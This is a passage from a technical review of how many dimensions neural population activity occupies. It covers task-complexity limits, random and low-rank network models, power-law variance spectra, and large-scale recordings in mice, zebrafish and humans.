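In monkey H, the measured dimension was 7.1, from 109 neurons. In monkey G, the NTC was 8.6 and the measured dimension was 4.6, from 42 neurons. Smoothness alone can therefore explain most of the gap between the number of neurons and the number of dimensions. Activity in monkey H with no structure beyond its smoothness would have had about ten dimensions. Gao and colleagues confirmed this kind of prediction by generating random smooth activity in 1,000 simulated neurons, for which the NTC and the measured dimension were both 26.

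### Comparing a measured dimension with the limit

If the measured dimension is close to the number of recorded neurons and far below the NTC, the experimenter has probably recorded too few neurons. If it is close to the NTC and far below the number of neurons, recording more neurons will not raise it, but a more complex task might. Only a dimension far below both suggests that the circuit restricts the activity more than the task and smoothness already do.

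Gao and colleagues place the reaching data in the middle category, and two checks support this. The dimension hardly changed when they discarded up to two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's. When they analysed shorter stretches of the reach, it fell roughly in proportion to their length. They predict that recording all 500 million or so neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would give no more than 10.5 and 8.6 dimensions for the two monkeys in this task, provided that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones.

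They conclude that motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of its activity allow. This slightly overstates the result, since the measured dimensions were 68% and 53% of the limit. The circuit may also restrict dimensionality, but much less than the raw comparison with 109 neurons suggests.

The NTC depends on the neurons as well as the task. The experimenter's design determines the ranges, but the correlation lengths depend on the neurons, so slow or broadly tuned neurons lower the limit. In De and Chaudhuri's population code for an angle, both the NTC and the participation ratio are about 0.4/σ, where σ is the tuning width as a fraction of a full turn. The same task therefore produces about four dimensions when σ is 0.1 and about forty when σ is 0.01. Ganguli, one of the theory's originators, also attributes dimensionality to both the complexity of the task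 and the way the brain encodes it in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*.

The dimension can fall well below the limit, so the theorem is not circular. Gao and colleagues simulated 400 neurons wired as a hidden chain, in which each stage amplified the signal and passed it on. The activity changed quickly, with a correlation time of 7.8 steps in a run of 800, which put the NTC at 102. But the last stages had far more variance than the others, and the measured dimension was only 40.

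The grid-cell torus is a biological example. In the standard model, where each cell's firing is a sum of three plane waves, fitting a bell curve to the central peak of the similarity gives a correlation length of 0.276 lattice spacings. For a square floor three spacings wide, the NTC is (2/π) × (3/0.276)², or about 75. The activity spans only six dimensions because it returns to earlier states as the animal crosses the floor. A wider floor would raise the NTC, but the activity would still span six dimensions. The low dimension here reflects how the cells encode position. The reaching data could not have shown this for motor cortex.

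The theorem applies to activity averaged over repeated trials, so it does not limit how activity varies from one trial to the next. It limits dimension as measured by the participation ratio, which a long tail of small components barely affects, so activity can have many such components and still satisfy the limit.

### How few neurons are enough

A small recording might give the right number of dimensions but still distort the shape of the activity. Gao and colleagues address this by treating a recording of M out of N neurons as a projection of the full activity onto M of its N axes. If each activity pattern is spread over many neurons and not specially aligned with any of them, this projection should behave like one onto M randomly chosen directions. Mathematicians had already proved that random projections preserve distances well.

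The distortion ε is the largest fractional error in the distance between any two states, after a correction for the overall shrinkage. To keep it below a chosen value with high probability, it is enough to record

M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

neurons, where the c's are constants. The size of the brain area enters only through a logarithm, which is why a tiny sample can be adequate. In simulations of random smooth activity, the size stopped mattering altogether above about 10,000 neurons. The requirement for 95% confidence then became roughly

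M ≈ (log₁₀ NTC + 3.5 K) / ε²

For monkey H's task, K is 2 and the NTC is 10.5, so keeping distortion to at most 20% requires (1.02 + 7)/0.04, or about 200 neurons. With the 109 neurons recorded, the formula gives a distortion of about 27%. Halving the distortion requires four times as many neurons. At 20% distortion, a task ten times as complex with the same number of parameters requires only 25 more neurons.

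For a three-dimensional task, in which a monkey reaches to any point on a sphere, Gao and colleagues estimate an NTC of about 25 and a minimum of about 300 neurons. They let both angles run through a full circle, although one of them needs only half a circle to cover a sphere, so the NTC should be nearer 13. This correction reduces the number of neurons only slightly, from about 300 to 290.

To test this on real neurons, the group treated each monkey's recorded neurons as the whole circuit and drew smaller samples from them. These samples distorted the activity about as much as random mixtures of all the recorded neurons did. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy also grew with the logarithm of the recording's duration, as predicted. This is good evidence that activity in these recordings is widely distributed, but it cannot show that 109 neurons represent 500 million.

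That further step assumes that the unrecorded neurons are statistically similar to the recorded ones. The assumption could fail if an area is laid out as a map, if its cell types behave differently, or if the recording spans several areas. Sparse activity, in which only a few neurons respond at a time, is also a problem because a sample can easily miss the neurons that matter. In the group's simulations, sparser activity still followed the logarithmic rule but required more neurons. A brain area with rare "soloists" of the kind Humphries describes would be worse, because a small random sample would usually contain none of them.

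### Random networks in short recordings

Low dimensionality is sometimes taken as a sign of specially organised wiring. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested this inference on a network with no designed structure. Their model follows the equation

dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij r_j + f_i, with r_i = φ(h_i)

Here h_i is the input current to neuron i, r_i is its firing rate, and φ is a function that levels off for large currents. The external input f_i is constant and represents the present behavioural context. Each connection strength J_ij is a random number with mean zero and variance g²/N. When g is greater than 1 and the external input is not too strong, the network keeps fluctuating chaotically. Over unlimited time, these fluctuations occupy a fixed fraction of the network's N dimensions, so a large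 network of this kind is high-dimensional.

No experiment lasts that long. For a recording that covers several correlation times, the group's result amounts to

1/D measured ≈ 1/D long-run + τ/T

The formula has the same form as Chun and colleagues' rule for small experiments, with T/τ in place of the number of stimuli. A recording of length T contains only about T/τ independent states, and ten states cannot reveal more than about ten dimensions. (Zhao and colleagues define τ so that unconnected neurons gain exactly one dimension per correlation time.) In the cortex τ is often around 100 milliseconds, which gives the following values:

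| Long-run dimension | Measured in 1 second | Measured in 10 seconds | Measured in 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 | 33 | 48 |
| 200 | 9.5 | 67 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |

A reaching movement lasts about a second. Over that time, networks whose long-run dimensions differ by a factor of twenty all look low-dimensional and almost identical.

Zhao and colleagues compared their predictions for 800 neurons with the dimensions that Gao and colleagues had measured in the two reaching monkeys. For windows longer than the correlation time, the random network's dimensions were as low as those in the recordings. For shorter windows the dimensions did not match, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to single-neuron details that their model leaves out.

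The match is weak evidence that motor cortex is wired at random. At these durations, the model's possible predictions span only about three dimensions and barely differ from the prediction for unconnected neurons. The theory is also least reliable for strong external inputs, close to the point where the chaos disappears. The result is more useful as a null model that experimenters have to rule out before attributing low dimensionality to special wiring, and measuring dimension over one second does not rule it out.

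Zhao and colleagues propose four measurements that go beyond the dimension of a single short recording, and give the result expected from the random network for each. In one, the experimenter varies the strength of the external input and measures the dimension of the fluctuations around the average response. As the input to the random network gets stronger, this dimension first rises to about 50% above its value without input, then falls. This pattern should be easier to recognise than an exact number of dimensions, but measuring the long-run dimension requires holding the context constant for a long time.

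Two other measurements compare activity in different contexts. The first, the similarity between average responses, depends mainly on single neurons and declines only slightly as the input grows, so it reveals little about the wiring. The second, the orientation of the fluctuations, depends on how the neurons interact. In the random network, this orientation changes quickly with stronger input, even between contexts with very similar average responses. If fluctuations in a real circuit kept the same orientation under strong, differing inputs, that would be evidence of additional structure.

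When input is weak, however, the random network's fluctuations also stay aligned across contexts, so the nearly parallel spaces that Gallego and colleagues found for different wrist and grasping tasks may not require special wiring either. Their surrogate test ruled out chance alignment but did not include a random recurrent network.

The remaining proposal is to count the dimensions of the average responses as the number of contexts grows. The prediction has the same form as before, with the number of contexts in place of T/τ. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier measurements from prefrontal cortex came close to this prediction. But they had to assume that each block of the task counted as two contexts, and the earlier study had counted the components needed for 80% of the variance instead of using the participation ratio. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that experimenters report the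 correlation time and the dimension over several window lengths, because most papers give only the dimension for the longest window.

### Networks that one variable describes exactly

In some networks the low dimension comes from the connections themselves. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018) studied such networks in *Linking Connectivity, Dynamics, and Computations in Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*. The rank of a connection matrix is the number of independent patterns from which its columns are built. In the simplest case the rank is one, and the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

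J_ij = m_i n_j / N

Every neuron has two fixed numbers, m_i and n_i. If we put this matrix into the equation that Zhao and colleagues use, the input that neuron i receives from the rest of the network becomes

Σ_j J_ij φ(h_j) = m_i q, where q = (1/N) Σ_j n_j φ(h_j)

The neurons' firing rates affect the network only through the single weighted sum q, which returns to each neuron in proportion to m_i. With a constant external input, the full equation is

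dh_i/dt = −h_i + m_i q + f_i

Now take any direction w that is perpendicular to both m and f. Multiplying each neuron's equation by w_i and adding them all up removes the terms in m and f, and leaves

d(w·h)/dt = −(w·h)

Activity in this direction therefore decays as e^(−t), where t is in units of the neurons' time constant, and drops below 1% of its initial value within five time constants. Since this is true of every such direction, the currents end up in the plane that contains m and f:

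h_i = κ m_i + v f_i

If m and f are not parallel, substituting this into the equation gives dκ/dt = −κ + q and dv/dt = −v + 1. The coordinate v simply settles at 1, whatever the rest of the network does. Once it has, one equation remains:

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ_j n_j φ(κ m_j + f_j)

This describes N neurons exactly with one variable. κ and the constants determine the current and firing rate of every neuron, and the equation for κ determines all future values of κ as long as the input stays the same. The derivation does not assume that N is large or use any averaging.

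A small example shows how such a network can compute something. Let m_i be +1 for half the neurons and −1 for the rest, let n_i = 2m_i, and use the hyperbolic tangent for φ. Without external input, the equation becomes

dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ

The variable κ has two stable values, about +1.92 and −1.92, and the network moves to one of them from any other state except exactly zero. An external input of strength b along m adds b to the right-hand side of the equation. Switching the network from the negative to the positive state takes a sustained input with b greater than about 0.53, and the network stays in its new state after the input ends. It therefore works as a switch with a memory. The same equation describes the network whether it has 100 neurons or a million.

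Such a summary meets the standard of replacement, because a program could discard the currents, keep only κ, and reproduce the network's behaviour. The program could also handle a new pattern of external input, which adds one coordinate whose effect on κ follows from the same derivation. A summary fitted to recordings could not do this, because it would have no axis for an input the experimenter had never used.

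The description is exact for the currents, but experimenters usually record spikes and estimate firing rates. As κ changes, the firing rates φ(κ m_i + f_i) generally trace a curve rather than a straight line, because different neurons level off at different values of κ. PCA may therefore need several axes to describe activity that has one intrinsic dimension.

Activity outside the plane can still affect the network, even though the number of dimensions is small. Suppose that n is perpendicular to both m and f, and an experimenter briefly pushes the currents along n. The push will decay, but while it lasts it can change q, and through q it changes κ. This is possible because n determines which activity the network responds to, even though the activity that the network produces by itself stays in the plane.

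Matrices of higher rank work in the same way. With R pairs of patterns, the currents settle into a space with at most R dimensions plus one for each pattern of external input, and R coupled equations replace the single equation for κ. This simplifies the description of the network only if R is much smaller than N. If the connections also include a full-rank random part, it keeps pushing activity out of the space, and the reduced equations become an approximation.

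Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, argue that low-rank connections may link low-dimensional activity to wiring in areas where neurons respond to mixtures of variables. They cite recent theoretical work in support. Confirming the link would require mapping both the connections and activity of the same neurons, or testing the models' predictions by perturbing the circuit.

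### Why low dimension does not identify the mechanism

A random network and a low-rank one can therefore both look low-dimensional in a one-second recording. Longer recordings can help distinguish them, but only if the experimenter lets the activity vary freely. The dimension then keeps growing in the random network and levels off in the low-rank one. If the experimenter instead repeats the same short reach and averages the trials, the NTC does not increase, so the dimension will level off in either network.

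A low-dimensional description can be correct and still not identify the wiring that produces it. Langdon and colleagues give the head-direction ring as an example. Either local excitation among the head-direction cells or structured inhibition between those cells and others that signal turning can sustain the ring. In the fruit fly, the map of connections showed that the mechanism is local excitation. The rodent circuit is still unknown.

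The rank-one switch shows why low measured dimension alone cannot establish how a network computes. If we change n_i from 2m_i to 0.5m_i, the network's currents still settle onto the same line, but κ now returns to zero after every input, so the network no longer stores which way it was last pushed. PCA could find the same single axis in recordings of both versions, because it shows where the activity varies but not what makes it change.

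## Recordings of thousands to a million neurons: how many dimensions are reliable

A monkey repeating the same short reach has little need for new patterns of activity in its motor cortex. To find out how many dimensions a brain area can use, experimenters have to vary the conditions widely and record many neurons at once. Since 2019, several groups have done this in mice, zebrafish and people. In mice and people, they found reliable signals spread over hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The groups disagree about how quickly these signals weaken from one dimension to the next, and about whether the number of dimensions levels off as recordings get larger.

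### The 1/n spectrum

Much of this work starts from the photograph experiment in mouse visual cortex. Stringer and colleagues applied cross-validated PCA to the responses of about 10,000 neurons to 2,800 images. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* reports that the reliable variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, with no sudden drop marking the end of the signal.

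Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similar, so the neurons' power law might simply have come from the images. Stringer and colleagues tested this by removing the correlations between neighbouring points from the images, and the neurons' power law persisted.

*The fractal brain*, a review of scale-free patterns in neuroscience, points out that the spectrum describes average firing rates in response to flashed images. It therefore shows how many different patterns the images evoke, but not how the activity moves through the space during a response.

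### Smoothness and the slope of the spectrum

Stringer and colleagues also proved that the spectrum of a smooth code cannot fall much more slowly than 1/n. A code is smooth, in their sense, if the change in the population's response, divided by the change in the stimulus, approaches a finite limit as the change in the stimulus shrinks. If a code is not smooth, two almost identical images could evoke very different activity.

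A model from Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, makes the reason easy to see. A population encodes a single angle θ, and its activity consists of waves of increasing frequency:

n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The variance of each wave is proportional to n^(−α), so the spectrum is a power law with exponent α. But the nth wave also goes through n cycles for every full turn of the angle, which makes it n times as sensitive to θ as its size alone would suggest. The squared sensitivity of the whole population is therefore

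S = Σ n² × n^(−α) = Σ n^(2−α)

This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3. With α = 4, it stays below 1.65 however many waves it includes. With α = 2.5, it is about 19 for the first 100 waves and 199 for the first 10,000, and it keeps growing even though the total variance stays below 1.35. In that case the late waves are tiny, but they change so quickly with the angle that they account for most of the response to a small change in it.

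A stimulus that varies in d independent ways has more waves at each frequency. The number of waves below a frequency f grows as f^d, so the nth wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d) instead of n. The sum becomes Σ n^(2/d − α), which is finite only if

α > 1 + 2/d

The exponent must therefore exceed 3 for a one-dimensional stimulus, 1.5 for a four-dimensional one and 1.25 for an eight-dimensional one. Photographs vary in so many ways that their lower limit is barely above 1. This derivation assumes that components with less variance have higher frequencies, but Stringer and colleagues proved the limit for smooth codes in general, as the number of neurons becomes very large.

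The formula predicts steeper spectra for simpler stimuli. Stringer and colleagues tested this with sets of low-dimensional stimuli, and the exponents rose. Tatsukawa and Teramae describe the agreement with 1 + 2/d as good. Some steepening would be expected even without the formula, because Gao and colleagues' theory shows that a task with fewer parameters leaves less room for activity to vary. The smoothness theory goes further by predicting a minimum exponent for each kind of stimulus.

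Stringer and colleagues concluded that visual cortex balances information against smoothness. A population carries the most information when its spectrum is flat and its neurons are uncorrelated, but its responses would then not be smooth. For natural images, an exponent close to 1 gives the flattest spectrum that smoothness allows. However, the theorem concerns the tail of an infinite spectrum, and the sum S is finite in any finite recording. To apply the theorem to mice, they had to assume that the slope they fitted to components 11 to 500 continues indefinitely.

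### A steeper tail

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed the same seven recordings and found a different slope. They argue that cross-validated PCA removes noise from the variances but not from the axes. Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, with strong noise along the diagonal between them. The direction with the most total variance is then close to the diagonal, where the signal's variance is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, the same as in the perpendicular direction. Cross-validated PCA would report two equal components instead of 4 and 1, which makes the spectrum look flatter than it is.

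Pospisil and Pillow's alternative estimates the average of the component variances, the average of their squares, the average of their cubes and so on. These averages can be calculated directly from the data, without finding the components' axes. For example, the sum of the squared variances equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. Noise and a limited number of stimuli do not bias the estimates. Pospisil and Pillow then search for the spectrum that best reproduces them. In simulations that resembled the seven recordings but had a known power law, their method recovered the exponent accurately, whereas cross-validated PCA underestimated it, especially when signal and noise had unrelated axes.

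In the real recordings, no single power law fitted the averages well. A broken power law fitted better in all seven recordings, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. Cross-validated PCA had given an average exponent of 1.01.

Whether this makes visual cortex lower-dimensional depends on the measure. The broken power law needed 357 components on average to reach 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for a 1/n spectrum, but its participation ratio was 1.68 times higher. Two idealised spectra of 10,000 components, calculated from the rounded exponents, show how both can be true:

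| | 1/n | Broken power law (0.5, then 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the first component | 10% | 6% |
| Share in the first 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Share in the first 100 | 53% | 64% |
| Share in the first 1,000 | 76% | 86% |
| Components for 75% of the variance | 866 | 275 |
| Participation ratio | 58 | 78 |

The first ten components hold the same share of the variance in both spectra. In the broken spectrum they are more equal in size, which raises the participation ratio, and the variance of later components falls off faster. The peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, calls the representation "substantially lower-dimensional". That is right if we count the components needed to reach a given share of the variance, but the preprint's participation ratio indicates higher dimensionality.

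The tail's exponent is also less certain than it looks when reported as a single number. Averages of squares, cubes and higher powers depend mostly on the largest components, so they constrain the first part of the spectrum more than the shape of the tail. Much of the tail's estimated shape comes from the assumption that it follows a power law.

If the exponent is 1.2, the code can still be smooth, but its spectrum is steeper than smoothness requires. An exponent of 1.2 would be the limit for stimuli with ten dimensions, and photographs surely have more. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise might explain the spectrum instead. According to older theory, the most efficient code has a flat spectrum when the input is clean, but when the input is noisy it averages over the input and has a steep spectrum.

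Their reanalysis also gives a practical reason to study the large components. The first ten had signal-to-noise ratios at least 4.9 times that of the average neuron, because many neurons carry the same signal and their noise averages out. In the published version, models of visual cortex predicted these components more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons.

### Whether a rough code loses information

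Tatsukawa and Teramae question the assumption that a code has to be smooth. They ask how precisely an ideal observer could work out the angle θ from the population's activity when there is noise of strength σ₁ on the stimulus and independent noise of strength σ₀ on each neuron. Their measure is Fisher information. Its reciprocal is the smallest error variance that any unbiased estimate can achieve. For weak noise, they derive

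I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁² S)

where S is the same sum that decides whether the code is smooth. When α is 3 or less, S grows without limit as neurons are added, but the information does not collapse. It approaches 1/σ₁², the precision that the noise on the stimulus would allow even if the neurons were perfect. A rough code amplifies the stimulus and the noise on it equally, so the extra sensitivity does no harm, and it drowns out the neurons' own noise.

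If both noise strengths are 0.01, a smooth code with α = 4 has a Fisher information of about 6,200, and any rougher code with α of 3 or less has 10,000. The typical error is 0.0127 radians for the smooth code and 0.01 radians for the rougher ones.

Tatsukawa and Teramae confirmed this by building a decoder and removing neurons from the model. When they started with the neurons that carried high frequencies, the decoder's precision hardly changed until very few neurons were left. When they started with those that carried low frequencies, precision fell early. The formula also shows that, with α = 2 and equal noise strengths, the ten lowest frequencies provide 10/11, or 91%, of the greatest possible information about the angle. In this model, a few low frequencies therefore preserve almost all the information about the stimulus, although the spectrum has an extremely long tail.

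This removes smoothness as a reason for the brain to avoid exponents below the limit, so Tatsukawa and Teramae propose energy use instead. Flatter spectra require more activity, which uses more energy. For a single angle, total activity is proportional to 1.64 when α = 2 and 1.20 when α = 3, so the steeper code uses 27% less energy without losing information. Beyond α = 3, information starts to fall. The best compromise is therefore α = 3, exactly Stringer and colleagues' limit, provided that energy is not weighted too heavily against information.

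The proof applies to an idealised population with wave-like tuning, weak noise and an optimal decoder. Real neurons send spikes, and a downstream brain area may not decode them optimally. Pospisil and Pillow's result also poses a problem. Tatsukawa and Teramae report that information still rises as the exponents fall when the spectrum has two slopes, but their energy argument explains only an exponent at the limit, not one that is 20% steeper.

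### A million neurons in mouse cortex

Neither explanation of the slope settles how many reliable dimensions there are. The photograph experiment used 2,800 images, so PCA could not find more than about 2,800 components. Manley and colleagues (2024) instead recorded spontaneous activity in up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. They used light-beads microscopy, a technique from Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory that increases the number of neurons researchers can record simultaneously about 100-fold. Several cameras filmed the mice as they ran on a treadmill, groomed or did whatever else they chose (Rockefeller University, *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*).

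The group counted reliable dimensions with shared variance component analysis, which looks for activity shared by two halves of the population. According to the documentation of the group's *scaling_analysis package*, the software runs this analysis on samples of neurons of different chosen sizes. It divides each sample in a checkerboard pattern, so that the two halves come from alternating patches of cortex. It then tests how well the animal's movements predict each shared component.

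The number of reliable dimensions rose with the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off. A World Wide abstract for a talk about the recording calls this "unbounded scaling". About sixteen dimensions that correlated with behaviour accounted for half of the neural variance. The other reliable dimensions accounted for the other half, and most of them had no immediate connection with behaviour or sensory input. According to Rockefeller University, these unconnected dimensions numbered in the thousands and made up more than 90% of all the reliable dimensions. They extended across the cortex, on timescales from minutes to less than a second.

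Sixteen dimensions hold half the variance, whereas a 1/n spectrum with 5,000 components would need 53. This concentration helps explain how laboratories could predict behaviour from much smaller recordings. In monkey visual cortex, *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared variability. Larger recordings mainly add weaker patterns, whose function is still unknown. Describing these as having "no connection with behaviour" means only that the movements the cameras captured did not predict them.

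### Where the participation ratio levels off

Other large recordings seem to contradict this result. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) imaged the whole brain of larval zebrafish ten times a second while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously. They divided each fish's activity into about 2,000 small regions and computed the participation ratio for random samples of these regions. The ratio grew with sample size and then levelled off.

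In terms of the average entries of the covariance matrix, the participation ratio for N neurons is

PR = N² × (mean variance)² / [N × mean squared variance + N(N − 1) × mean squared covariance]

When N is small, the first term in the denominator dominates and the ratio is proportional to N. In small groups of neurons from rat sensory cortex, *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* found linear growth of this kind. When N is large, the second term takes over, N² cancels, and the ratio approaches

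(mean variance)² / mean squared covariance

Suppose every neuron has a variance of 1 and the typical correlation between two neurons, positive or negative, is 0.05. As more neurons are recorded, the ratio approaches a limit of 1/0.05² = 400. It is 80 dimensions for 100 neurons, 286 for 1,000, 385 for 10,000 and just under 400 for a million. The ratio levels off whenever the average squared covariance stays the same as the recording grows.

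Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, found the same behaviour in mouse cortex. They analysed 26 recordings of 125 to 520 neurons each from the visual areas of mice that were free to run on a treadmill in front of a blank grey screen. They used a statistical model to divide each recording into periods with roughly steady firing rates, and computed the participation ratio within each one. When they used the formula to extrapolate the ratio to larger populations, it levelled off by a few thousand neurons.

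To test extrapolation from a few hundred neurons to thousands, the group also imaged up to about 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex of mice. They predicted the ratio for the full recordings from random samples of 275 neurons, and on average the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction.

Dahmen and colleagues trace the limit to the wiring. The mean squared covariance has two sources: an average tendency of neurons to fire together, and the spread of covariances around that average. In these recordings, the spread mattered far more. Their explanation is that in a strongly connected network, signals travel between two neurons along many long chains of synapses. The chains differ from pair to pair, so some pairs become positively correlated and others negatively correlated. For a whole network of N neurons, their theory gives

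PR / N = (1 − R²)²

Here R measures how strongly activity feeds back through the network, and the network becomes unstable when R reaches 1. In a network of 10,000 neurons, an R of 0.8 gives about 1,300 dimensions and an R of 0.9 about 360. The group estimated R to be above 0.8 in 93% of the periods they analysed and above 0.9 in 17%.

Small changes in R therefore have large effects on the dimension. Between two periods in the same recording, the dimension typically changed by about half its average value or more, so the number of dimensions depends partly on the animal's current state. Dahmen and colleagues stress how strongly the wiring restricts activity, but at least hundreds of dimensions remain.

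### How a count can grow while the ratio stays fixed

The participation ratio depends on how large the components are, while Manley and colleagues counted every component they could distinguish from noise. Dahmen and colleagues warn that their own conclusion may not apply to such counts. A simple calculation shows how much the two measures can differ.

Suppose that the variance of the kth component falls as k^(−1.5), and that every component involves neurons throughout the population. If an experimenter records ten times as many neurons, ten times as many contribute to each component, and its variance becomes ten times as large. Independent noise along any single axis stays the same size, so weaker components emerge from it. The number of detectable components then grows as N^(2/3). If 1,000 neurons reveal ten components, larger recordings give these results:

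| Neurons | Reliable components | Participation ratio of those components | Share of their variance in the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 46 | 4.5 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 215 | 5.1 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 53% |

The count of reliable dimensions grows a hundredfold and would keep growing with more neurons, but the participation ratio cannot exceed 5.7, and two components always hold more than half of the variance. Depending on the measure they used, one group could correctly report unbounded dimensionality in this population and another could correctly report saturation.

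The way experimenters choose neurons matters too. Wang and colleagues took random samples from the whole brain, and found that the spectrum has nearly the same shape in small samples as in large ones. They explain this with a model in which each neuron occupies a point in an abstract "functional space", where neurons with similar activity are close together. If correlations decline slowly with distance in this space, as distance^(−μ) in d dimensions, then the rth largest variance in a random sample of N neurons is proportional to

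N × r^−(1 − μ/d)

The variances of the large components are therefore proportional to N, as in the calculation above. When μ is small compared with d, the spectrum is also close to 1/r, although the model does not assume smooth codes.

A microscope that records every neuron in one region does not take a random sample of the brain. Nearby neurons often have similar activity, which raises the mean squared covariance and lowers the level at which the participation ratio settles. Widening the field of view adds neurons that are less correlated with the first ones, and the ratio can start to rise again. Wang and colleagues therefore treat random samples, samples from one anatomical region and samples of functionally similar neurons as separate cases, each with its own growth curve.

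The zebrafish study also could not have detected all the dimensions that Manley and colleagues counted. Each of its 2,000 regions was about 17 micrometres wide and probably combined several neurons, so differences between neighbouring neurons would have averaged out. The weaker dimensions in the mouse recording were fine-grained patterns of this kind. Computing both measures on the same recording, with the same rule for choosing neurons, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

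### The human visual cortex

Nobody can record a million single neurons in a healthy person, but functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) analysed scans of people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes several times.

Their method resembles cross-validated PCA but is stricter. They used some of the photographs to find directions along which the responses to repeated showings varied together. They then measured the covariance along those directions on held-out photographs, so a chance pattern in the first set would give zero on average in the second. Because the late components were too weak to detect one by one, they averaged them in bins that widened with rank.

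The reliable variance followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in rank. When the photograph labels were shuffled, the covariance averaged zero, and the real values were about ten times the upper range of the shuffled ones. The same power law held in every participant and in several visual areas.

Two people could have identical spectra even if their dimensions represented different things. To compare the dimensions themselves, Gauthaman and colleagues rotated one person's activity to match another's as closely as possible on one set of photographs, then tested the match on others. People shared many dimensions, well beyond the few largest. The number of photographs that everyone had seen limited how far down the spectrum the comparison could go. Shared dimensions are unlikely to be noise or a peculiarity of one brain, so this is stronger evidence for a long tail of reliable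 dimensions than one person's spectrum alone.

fMRI is a coarse instrument, however. Each measurement covers a cube about 1.8 millimetres wide, which contains many thousands of neurons, and it follows their blood supply instead of their spikes. A dimension in these data is a pattern across such cubes, so it does not correspond to a dimension in a recording of single neurons. The bins show that groups of late components carry a reliable signal, but not that each component does. The group also found a similar slope in a frontal region outside the visual system, where the signal was about ten times weaker. They take this as a hint that the power law extends beyond visual cortex. It could also mean that something common to all fMRI signals, such as the way they blur across space, helps to set the slope.

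The fitted exponent was 1.6 and agreed closely between participants, but Gauthaman and colleagues warn that its value depends on the statistical method. It cannot be compared directly with the exponent of about 1 in mice. Gauthaman and colleagues expect the full number of dimensions to be comparable to the number of neurons in human visual cortex, about 4 to 6 billion. That would extend the trend to ranks several hundred thousand times higher than those they measured.

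### What "unbounded" means

"Unbounded" here means that the reliable variance kept declining smoothly across all the dimensions the experiment could measure. A larger experiment would probably reveal more dimensions, though never more than the network has units. The number that a study reports therefore depends mostly on how many neurons, images or minutes of activity it included.

An unbounded spectrum can still concentrate most of its variance in a few dimensions if it falls steeply enough. For example, in a scale-free (power-law) spectrum with 10,000 components and an exponent of 1, the first ten components hold 30% of the variance and the participation ratio is 58. With an exponent of 1.6, the first ten hold 82% and the participation ratio is 4.5.

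The slope also determines how much variance additional components explain. With an exponent of 1, every tenfold increase in the number of components adds another 23 or 24 percentage points of the variance. The second hundred components therefore add far less than the first hundred, but the thousands that follow still account for a large share together. With an exponent of 1.6, the variance left out shrinks about fourfold with each tenfold increase, from 18% after ten components to 4% after a hundred. For a mouse's spontaneous neural activity, sixteen dimensions leave out half of the variance, and capturing nearly all the reliable signal would take thousands.

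## Evidence on whether the remainder is noise or is used

Most of the reliable dimensions in the million-neuron recordings had no detectable connection with what the mouse was doing. Reliability rules out noise that arises separately in each neuron, but it does not show that the brain uses these dimensions for anything. The remainder of a summary may contain:

- independent noise, which arises separately in each neuron or in the recording equipment
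- signals about something the experimenter did not measure, such as the animal's own movements
- activity that has no effect on the present readout but may affect it later
- activity that has little variance but that the task needs

Most remainders probably contain some of each.

### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Independent noise does the least harm because averaging over a population removes it, as Whiteway, Socha and colleagues (2019) explain in *Characterizing the nonlinear structure of shared variability*. A summary can therefore leave it out without losing anything. For example, suppose a change in the stimulus makes each of N neurons fire one more spike per second, and each neuron's noise has a standard deviation of one. The summed activity changes by N, but the standard deviation of the summed noise is only √N. The change is therefore 10 times as large as the noise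 with 100 neurons, and 100 times as large with 10,000.

Stringer and colleagues, who ran the photograph experiment, measured this noise in nine recordings of spontaneous activity, each from about 11,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. They compared two halves of the population and found that reliable variance made up 97% of the first shared component, about half of the 50th and about 9% of the 512th. The late components were mostly but not entirely noise.

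Whether noise shared between neurons matters depends on its direction. Suppose a change in the stimulus raises one neuron's rate and lowers another's by the same amount, so the best readout subtracts one rate from the other. The subtraction cancels any fluctuation that raises both rates equally, but no readout can remove a fluctuation that raises the first and lowers the second, because it looks exactly like a change in the stimulus.

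Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, work with a formula for the information that the best linear readout can extract about a small change in the stimulus:

I = Σ |f′|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

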